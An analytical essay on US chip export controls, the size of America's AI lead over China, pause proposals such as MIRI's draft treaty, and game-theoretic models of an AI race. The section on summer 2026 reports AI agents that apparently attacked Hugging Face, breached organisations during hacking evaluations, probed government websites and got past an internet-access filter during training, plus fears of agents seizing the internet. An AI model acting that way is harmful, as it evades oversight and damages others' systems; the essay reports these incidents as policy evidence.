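A rival with half the leader's computing power would be six months behind. With a quarter it would be a year behind, and with a tenth about 20 months. Each halving of the rival's computing power adds six months, so selling China enough chips to double its computing power would shorten the US lead by six months. The formula is only a guide. A real rival would acquire more chips over time and catch up sooner. But part of the fall in costs comes from better chips, which a country under an effective embargo would not get, and that would lengthen the lead.

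The formula also helps assess Chatham House's objection that developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms. If costs fell sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, the same advantage in chips would provide half as much time. The gap in capability would be just as large, but safety researchers need time, so the objection weakens the case for the buffer more than the military case for denial.

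Amodei doubted that the controls were the main reason for the ingenuity of DeepSeek's engineers. The company reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was within two or three times what the major American AI companies had. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. On this view, licensed sales could do more damage than smuggling. Washington licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 chips, which approached the scale he had in mind, although Nvidia reported selling almost none of them.

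Aschenbrenner puts less weight on chips than Amodei does. In 2024 he wrote that China could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two or three times the American cost for the same performance. He thought China could afford the difference, since making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres, and China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck, and says China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity.

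They disagree less than they appear to, because Aschenbrenner also called the number of chips China could make a critical open question. A country may be able to design a good chip long before its factories can produce millions of them. That delay could decide the outcome if AGI arrives within a few years, but if AGI takes ten or fifteen years, China will probably have had time to learn to mass-produce good chips.

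### A policy that does not need China's agreement

Both men favour denial partly because they do not believe a treaty would work. Aschenbrenner argues that a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. It would therefore be tempted to break an agreement, and would expect its rival to be tempted too.

Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI would resemble an agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their nuclear weapons, under which the first to cheat could have threatened everyone else. The large cuts they agreed to in the 1980s left each with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. Amodei likewise sees no meaningful way to enforce a halt. He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

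The Commerce Department can refuse an export licence without Beijing's agreement. That is a considerable advantage if AGI is two years away and a treaty would take three years to negotiate. It also lets the United States start with denial and still negotiate later.

Denial still depends on other people, though. The Netherlands and Japan have to restrict their chipmaking tools, data-centre owners in South-East Asia have to turn away Chinese customers, and successive American governments have to support the policy. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security as AI advanced. Dubach's later review of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, lists looser export controls and commercial deals among the developments that contradicted them. An American president can abandon denial without breaking a treaty or consulting anyone, so it is a fragile basis for a plan that needs several years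 to work.

### Fewer builders

Denial might also reduce the number of developers able to build a dangerous system. If five American and three Chinese developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 34%. If a lack of chips kept the three Chinese developers out, it would fall to about 23%.

The true benefit would probably be smaller. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a method that fails for one may fail for all of them, and then it hardly matters whether five companies use it or eight. Denial would also only delay the Chinese companies, which helps if somebody discovers a safer method in the meantime and shares it. The risk from the five American companies remains whatever happens in China.

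Aschenbrenner also worries about governments much weaker than China's. He fears that North Korea might steal a superintelligence and use it to design biological weapons that its own few scientists could not. He wants the United States to lead a non-proliferation system like the one for nuclear weapons, in which other countries gave up the bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Restricting chips would help with this even if China eventually made its own, since North Korea has no prospect of doing so.

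### Who would control a system that obeys

If developers do learn to control superintelligence, it matters greatly who owns it. Amodei relied mainly on this point in his January 2025 essay and did not mention extra time for safety work. He wrote that if China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have AI smarter than almost all humans, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not obtain them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Amodei considered well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which of these happens.

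*The Adolescence of Technology* warns that armed drones would never refuse an order, and that AI could read a whole country's communications to find dissenters before they organised. Aschenbrenner adds that no past dictatorship has been permanent, but that a ruler with obedient robotic police and soldiers would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt.

Katzke and Futerman use the same reasoning against an American victory, and Amodei partly agrees with them. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, democracies second, and AI companies such as his own fourth. He wants democracies to ban themselves from using mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and he worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones. An advocate of denial only has to trust the American government more than the Chinese one.

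The argument about the builder's values deserves less weight if whoever builds superintelligence is unlikely to control it. With a 90% chance of control, the builder's values matter in most possible futures. With a 10% chance, they matter in very few, and almost everything depends on whether a lead would raise that chance. People who are deeply pessimistic about alignment should therefore give this argument little weight and judge denial almost entirely on the argument about time.

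### How large is the American lead?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models as roughly equal to those of America's second-tier companies. One of them, Yi-Large, matched OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, but was much further behind on some tasks, such as practical programming. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a lag of seven to ten months means that Chinese models can complete tasks between a third and a sixth as long as the best American models can.

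More recent comparisons use scores, which are hard to convert into months. Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53 in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). Later that month the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, just ahead of two other Chinese models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. That put it about seven points behind the leaders, but the gap grew to about twelve on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

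A single release can therefore change the apparent lead by more than half. The comparison also mixes nationality with openness, because all three Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American ones are closed. A Chinese company could have a stronger unpublished model, and American companies certainly have unreleased models. An index also doesn't show whether the gap is the same in every field. A country could be a year behind in one security skill, such as hacking, and nearly level in another.

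Advocates of denial need to know how long China would take to catch up if the United States paused, and even a perfect measurement of today's gap would not fully answer that question. Chinese developers can learn from American successes and so waste less effort on ideas that fail. If the Americans paused, Chinese developers would have to find their own way and might slow down. An eight-month lag might then allow a pause of more than eight months, provided that Chinese developers could not steal what the Americans had already built.

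### Theft and copying

Aschenbrenner regards theft as the greatest threat to the American lead. He attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and thought America's advantage in them might soon be worth as much as having a cluster of chips ten times larger. By the formula above, that would be a lead of about 20 months. But he expected China to steal the most important ideas, which he said somebody could explain in an hour-long call, unless American companies greatly improved their security.

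The theft of a finished model would be worse. China could use the stolen model for AI research, and if it took fewer precautions than the United States, it might reach superintelligence first. In the worked example, if the leader's model were stolen at the start of a six-month stop, its rival could use the model to advance throughout the stop.

Chip denial limits the damage from a stolen model, because the model still needs chips to run, but it doesn't prevent that damage. The plan therefore needs security against theft as well as chip denial. AI companies are not ready to provide that security. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, and in April 2026 it reported that it had launched those projects. A company still at the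 research stage cannot count on keeping its secrets from China during a long pause.

Distillation, training a model on a rival model's answers, is a milder problem. If it reduced the rival's initial lag in the example from four months to two, the leader's margin under denial would fall from eight months to four, and a six-month stop would no longer be safe. But a rival can distil only from models it can query, so a leader that stopped before releasing its most capable system would give rivals nothing new to copy. Distillation therefore shortens America's lead in commercial products more than its lead in the unreleased systems that would be most dangerous.

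### What the companies did in the summer of 2026

The case for a buffer depends on developers who are ahead using some of their time for safety. Several American companies did stop parts of their work between July and September 2026, nearly always because something had gone wrong.

OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It announced the pause on 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during hacking evaluations, halted external evaluations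 of that type. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave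 no date.

Mark Zuckerberg disclosed that Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). At the same time, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These episodes are encouraging because they show that companies will sometimes stop even when rivals are close. They also weaken the claim that a developer needs a large lead before it can be cautious. But the pauses whose length we know lasted weeks, and much of each company's work continued during them. A six-month halt would be a far greater sacrifice, and no leading company has yet stopped for that long. Chinese developers did not overtake the Americans on Artificial Analysis's index during these weeks, but the pauses were too short to test whether they would overtake them in a longer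 one.

### A lead over whom?

For a company deciding whether to stop, the nearest rival matters most, and in September 2026 that rival was American. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied, with the best open Chinese models several points behind. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and Anthropic responded with Opus 5.5 less than three weeks later. American companies cite China when they ask the government for chip controls or faster construction, and some of their leaders plainly worry about it. But the evidence from that month suggests that competition with each other did more to set their pace.

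Anthropic's rules illustrate the problem. Its earlier policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

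One of them applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The February version defined "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, and would delay development and deployment as needed, ["until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead"](#).

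Second, Anthropic promises that if every close competitor can also make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work until it has done so.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that people worried about racing fear most. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The change was controversial. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the new approach, accepts that Anthropic had given the impression that it would pause unilaterally, though the company had always been able to revise its policy. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the clause about a lead but adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

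The clause supports part of the case for denial, because in it Anthropic, a leading developer, says it can promise to wait only when it is ahead. But the clause covers competitors in any country. If China fell five years behind, the clause would still not require Anthropic to delay while OpenAI was close. A national lead would provide time for safety only if somebody stopped the American companies from racing one another.

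### Spending the lead on speed

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both see this difficulty but answer it differently. Aschenbrenner, as Dubach notes, wanted the American government to take over the leading AI companies, which would let one authority decide when to stop. Amodei wants industry standards and regulation to govern competition among companies in the democracies. By late 2026 the United States had done neither. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Amodei called that month for companies to coordinate the pace of development.

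A government with a lead would also be strongly tempted to use it to gain lasting superiority instead of pausing for safety work. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei suggested that a temporary American lead could become a durable one once AI helps to improve AI. That happens only if the leader keeps going. A leader that stops for six months loses six months of compounding growth, and the faster AI is improving itself, the more progress it gives up with each month of delay. A government seeking lasting superiority would therefore be least willing to pause when safety work would be most valuable.

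Advocates of denial can answer that a government could manage some of both with a two-year lead, but neither with a two-month lead. This is correct, and it is the best reason to want the longer lead. The argument would be more convincing if there were a rule about how to use the lead. Congress could, for example, require American developers to pass an independent safety review before training systems beyond a certain capability, for as long as the country remained well ahead. The export bills now before Congress might lengthen the American lead, but they would leave each company to decide what to do with the extra time.

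## Proposals that keep chip controls and seek an agreement with China

The United States can withhold chips from China while it negotiates, and people who want a pause have often expected chip controls to help enforce one. In September 2023, a group of forecasters and activists who all considered AI dangerous debated whether to pause it. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* that they could not agree on what counted as a pause or whether it would help, but came closer to agreeing on how a successful pause would work. Participating governments would ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4 and stop exporting chips to governments that refused to join.

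Newer proposals differ mainly over whether China should get American chips if it cooperates, which largely determines what Beijing would gain by agreeing. Amodei would keep the controls either way. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, would let China buy chips once it joined a halt and deny them to countries that stayed out.

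### Preparing to slow down

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). More than 1,300 people eventually signed. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI progress, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Their main concern was AI that automates AI research.

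They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that endorses the request, stresses that they want mechanisms for future coordination. Washington could therefore agree without lifting chip controls or stopping training runs. It would then have inspection methods ready if AI research suddenly sped up, when there might be no time to invent them.

The US government had already shown that it could hold back its own companies' products. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. However, these measures restricted access to finished models, and a country can keep training models it does not release.

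The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes starting with domestic regulation and extending it to other countries later. On this view, slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. Domestic limits would also give Beijing some evidence that Washington was not simply trying to get further ahead.

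### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

In January 2026 Amodei saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt. He still opposed one in September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

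Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models can teach them a great deal, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
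2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants the chip controls to continue throughout. He supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down on their own.

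He reconciles the two policies by arguing that chip controls lengthen the democracies' lead, that they can use some of it to slow down, and that an agreement with China would let them slow down further without falling behind. But a common slowdown would not help China catch up. If China is four months behind and both countries halve their speed, it will be eight months behind. Beijing would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, and if its leaders feared one, that could be reason enough to agree, but China would remain second and short of chips.

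Amodei kept to this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and described a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He outlined American legislation with outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Such a law would fill a gap in the case for a larger lead by requiring American companies to use some of that lead for safety.

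*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei has to assume that competent management and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable. Anyone who doubts this will want a halt rather than slower progress under American leadership. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that he thinks Amodei wants, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

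### How Beijing answered

China responded to Amodei's first essay within two days. Asked about it on 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

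The Chinese responses left room for cooperation. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). But he also warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. Worrying mainly about foreign enemies using AI may lead a government to want more of it, instead of giving it a reason to stop as a fear of losing control would.

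Trump rejected the essay's premise too. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Amodei was therefore proposing an agreement that neither government had asked for, on terms Beijing regarded as hostile.

The November rule on remote access to chips came less than two months after the two governments agreed to talk about AI. Guo called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the common understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised unspecified measures to protect China's interests, but Xinhua reported no threat to leave the talks. So far, chip controls and modest diplomacy have coexisted. Letting American inspectors into its data centres would be a far bigger step for Beijing, and it might refuse while Washington was still tightening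 the controls.

### A halt that the United States would also observe

MIRI's researchers would instead use chip controls to help enforce a worldwide halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead the halt, which might last for decades. Governments could lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

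The United States and China come first because they have most of the leading developers, but they could not maintain a halt by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody stopped other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition therefore has to attract almost every other country and keep dangerous quantities of chips from any that refuse.

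At first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement, but they could add other members later. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly as the technology develops.

Members would give up training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, as well as research that could lead to superintelligence. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. But members could keep using existing models, making chips and training small models. The technical body could exempt safer projects, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Companies would still own their data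 centres.

Countries outside the agreement would face much tighter restrictions:

| | Members | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with every sale tracked | Presumption of denial |
| Tools for making AI chips | Only with the Executive Council's unanimous consent | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with the technical body's permission |
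| Renting AI chips in a member country | Allowed, under monitoring | Allowed, under monitoring, unless members decide to ban it |

China's membership would reverse much of current American policy. The US government would by default approve sales of American AI chips to Chinese companies, but it could still veto sales of chipmaking tools. Scher and colleagues are stricter about tools because a factory can supply new chips for much longer than the few years an AI chip lasts. Without the veto, a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

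The same rule would be hard to defend in Washington because it would give China a veto over the American chip industry in exchange for an American veto over China's. It covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, so an American chip factory would need Beijing's consent to buy new machines for making AI chips. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

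Taiwan presents another problem, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under an agreement that includes the United States. It could accept inspections of its chip factories in the same way, without Beijing having to recognise it as a state.

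A country that stayed outside the coalition and tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt its project. The promise of chips should attract countries that want data centres but cannot make their own processors. It would appeal less to China, which already makes some AI chips and hopes to make more. Without China, the coalition would not be worthwhile, because its members would be halting while their strongest rival continued.

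Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, reveal sensitive information to inspectors and impose costs on industry. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then moving to the full agreement as political support grows. Their plan suits a government that considers even a 10% risk of extinction intolerable, but one that puts the risk at 1% would probably find the drawbacks too great.

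### What the controls are worth in a negotiation

Chip controls are useful in bargaining only if Washington is prepared to lift them. A negotiator who promises to keep them whatever happens, as Amodei recommends, has nothing to offer on chips. The controls can still put pressure on Beijing, but Beijing has little reason to make concessions if the controls will remain anyway.

Their value also depends on how much China wants the chips. Nvidia sold almost none of the H200s that Washington licensed for China, partly because Beijing has its own restrictions on buying them. That suggests Chinese leaders care more about building a domestic industry than about buying more Nvidia chips. But Chinese companies clearly want more American chips, since they rent so many abroad. An offer of a reliable, legal supply might therefore appeal more to the companies than to the officials who would negotiate it.

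The offer will probably lose value as China makes better chips and developers learn to do more with fewer. If Washington intends to trade the controls, it should do so within a few years. Waiting makes sense only if it expects the controls to produce a decisive lead in the meantime.

The trade is also hard to balance because China would need at most a day to withdraw a promise to stop training, while the United States could not recall chips it had already delivered. The United States could instead send the chips in instalments to data centres that inspectors could monitor. Because chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, China would depend on further deliveries, which the United States could stop if it found a violation. This would work as long as China could not replace the imports.

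Congress may make such a trade more difficult. If it passes the AI Overwatch Act, a president could not offer Beijing Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months without new legislation. A ban can give a negotiator leverage if the other side believes that only a good agreement will persuade legislators to lift it. For that to work, Congress should specify in the law what kind of agreement would be sufficient.

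### An offer that Beijing could refuse

The United States would lose little by offering a conditional pause. If Beijing refused, the United States would keep its models, chips and export controls, and its companies could carry on working. Washington would also learn something about China's intentions, although a refusal might only mean that Beijing disliked the terms.

Alexander complained in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents refuse to discuss this proposal. In his satirical dialogue, a supporter suggests negotiating a mutual pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would win if the United States paused alone. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he quotes two supporters of a joint one. The activist group PauseAI says China would have to sign the treaty, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, wants major powers to declare their willingness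 to stop together. David Krueger, who spoke at a protest for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

The supporter in the dialogue also raises the objections that Alexander wants people to discuss. China might refuse, or sign and then cheat, and a pause would delay some of AI's benefits. He suggests that the two countries could set up the mechanisms for a pause now and agree in advance on the danger signs that would start it and the safety results that would end it. Meanwhile, people could keep using existing chatbots.

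Alexander is right that the usual reply misses the point of a conditional proposal, but he understates the support for acting alone. Opponents who take "pause" to mean that the United States would stop by itself are sometimes right. Some campaigners would prefer a unilateral American pause to none, because it would slow progress worldwide, and the AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for slowing American companies before any agreement.

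The distinction may also be less clear in practice. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that America's national security establishment would strongly oppose a unilateral pause, and that the president would either veto it or try to turn it into an international one. If so, a campaign for a domestic pause could push the government towards negotiations even if Congress never passed a law. The campaign could also convince officials that everyone who talks about a pause secretly wants the United States to stop first, and make them less willing to negotiate.

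Beijing will take the offer seriously only if the United States can inspect Chinese data centres, open its own to inspection and make American companies stop, and preparing to do so takes money and legislation. Talks could also give China a reason to delay, for instance if it expected a better bargain once its chip factories had improved. Washington can reduce this risk by keeping the controls in force until an agreement takes effect. The larger risk is that China accepts and then cheats, so the offer's safety depends mostly on verification.

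### Would China accept second place?

Some advocates of restraint think chip controls make even a conditional pause less likely. They argue that China will accept a limit on AI only if the same limit applies to the United States, just as the United States would refuse to stay permanently behind China. Chinese leaders have watched their country catch up with the technological frontier in many industries since 1990. The Communist Party teaches that China suffered a century of humiliation because richer powers had better technology. Its leaders are unlikely to sign a treaty that keeps China behind in AI.

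If the ceiling has to be equal, the United States must either stop and wait for China to catch up or cut its own capabilities to China's level. The larger its lead, the more it would give up either way. If chip denial halved China's speed, for example, a four-month American lead would grow to eight months. An American president who agreed to wait would then give up eight months of advantage instead of four, and would have to trust China to stop once it caught up. For Beijing, chip denial would make China's inferiority more obvious and a treaty that preserved it more humiliating.

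Alexander replies that the country losing a race has more reason to stop it. A freeze would protect China from an American breakthrough it could not match, so a larger American lead should make Beijing more eager to agree.

Some invented numbers help to test both claims. Let each government value being first to a controllable superintelligence at 100, being second at 0, an equal halt at 50 and a catastrophe at minus 100. Without chip denial, the United States has a 60% chance of being first. With denial, it has an 80% chance. The risk of catastrophe is the same whoever wins. If neither country halts, then:

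- Without denial, Washington does better from a halt once it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 6%.
- With denial, it does better from a halt only if it puts the risk above about 17%.
- Beijing does better from an equal halt in both cases, even if it sees no risk at all.

In this example, Alexander is right that denial increases China's gain from a halt. But Beijing was already willing to agree without the extra gain, while Washington must now fear AI much more before it will agree. Denial helps only if Beijing would otherwise have refused. For example, Chinese leaders might think they are likely to win until the controls persuade them otherwise. But if they expect to overcome the controls with their own chips, they may prefer to wait.

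The history of arms control gives each side of this debate some support. The Soviet Union agreed with the United States to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when the Americans had several times as many warheads, so a country that is behind will sometimes accept limits. But the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal. China, which did not yet have the bomb, denounced the treaty and tested its first bomb the following year. In the naval treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three-fifths of the American level, but it came to resent the limit and left the treaty in the 1930s. These cases suggest that a country may accept second place for a time if it feels secure there, but will be reluctant to do so if it expects to catch up.

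Equal rules might still leave China at a disadvantage. MIRI's draft would put the same limit on new training in both countries but let each keep using the models it already had. American companies could keep selling their best systems, while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. The United States would give up its lead in future development but keep much of its present lead, at least for a while. Beijing could reasonably ask for access to the American models, or for permission to train up to their level under inspection before the limit took effect.

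China could also use a halt to catch up in chipmaking. If it broke the agreement after five years, it might have enough factories to take the lead from the United States. MIRI's draft limits chip production and tools to prevent this, but those limits would keep China behind in an industry it is determined to master. Negotiators would have to decide how much catching up to allow in chips as well as in AI, and a longer American lead would make that harder to settle.

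## Is racing each country's best reply to the other?

Many opponents of a pause accept that both countries would be safer if neither built superintelligence, but expect each to build it anyway. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. The think tank cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

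The reply assumes that racing is America's best choice whatever China does. Game theory can test that assumption by treating the two countries as players who each choose a strategy and receive a payoff that depends on both choices. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Nobody can measure the payoffs from superintelligence, so these models cannot predict what governments will do, but they are useful for working out what a government would have to believe for racing to be its best choice.

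### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, and they illustrate it with the payoffs below. The American payoff comes first in each cell. (Their printed table fits their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

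| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 10 from restraint and only 2 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and the United States' choice depends on what it expects China to do.

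Let q be the probability that China holds back. The United States' expected payoff is 10q if it holds back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it races. Holding back is better when 10q > 1 + q, so the United States should hold back if it thinks the probability that China will do the same is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

The threshold is this low because a country gets so little by racing alone. If a lone racer got 6 instead of 2, restraint would be the better choice only if q were above 20%. If it got 9, q would have to be above 50%. If it got more than 10, each country would race even if certain that the other would hold back, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual race would be as bad as before, but fear of it would no longer be enough to keep restraint stable.

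The payoff for restraining while the rival races matters just as much. Katzke and Futerman set it at 0, only slightly below the payoff from a mutual race, although they also assume that governments regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If it were −10, each country would need to be about 58% confident that the other would restrain. If it were −100, each would need to be about 93% confident. In general:

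required confidence = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a is what a country loses by restraining itself when its rival races, and b is what it loses by racing when its rival restrains itself.

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors would not need to be perfect, because the required confidence is always below certainty. This is true of any trust dilemma, but meeting a threshold of 93% would take much better inspections than meeting one of 11%. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises alone would be enough, because no realistic penalty for breaking a promise would outweigh a threat to a country's survival.

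The same reasoning applies to the government described earlier, which accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe rather than wait and risk China building superintelligence. If an agreement cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5%, the government would wait, even though its own technology would be no safer.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, derives the payoffs from the risk of losing control. If neither country builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If one builds it and keeps control, the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of D. With a risk r of losing control, a country that builds alone can expect:

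(1 − r)W − rD

A country will answer restraint with restraint if this is below zero, which happens when r is greater than W ÷ (W + D). The risk must be above 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, above 10% if it is nine times as bad, and above 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a system and controlled it. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the risk of catastrophe was well above 50%. The post argues that this figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. The threshold also does not depend on how bad losing the race would be.

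The harm of losing still affects how much each side must trust the other. Under the post's payoffs, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 12% would hold back only if it were at least 81% confident that its rival would too. It would need 44% confidence at a risk of 20%, and 11% at a risk of 50%. Ash's worry about a secret project is therefore most serious when the risk is barely high enough to make a pause worthwhile.

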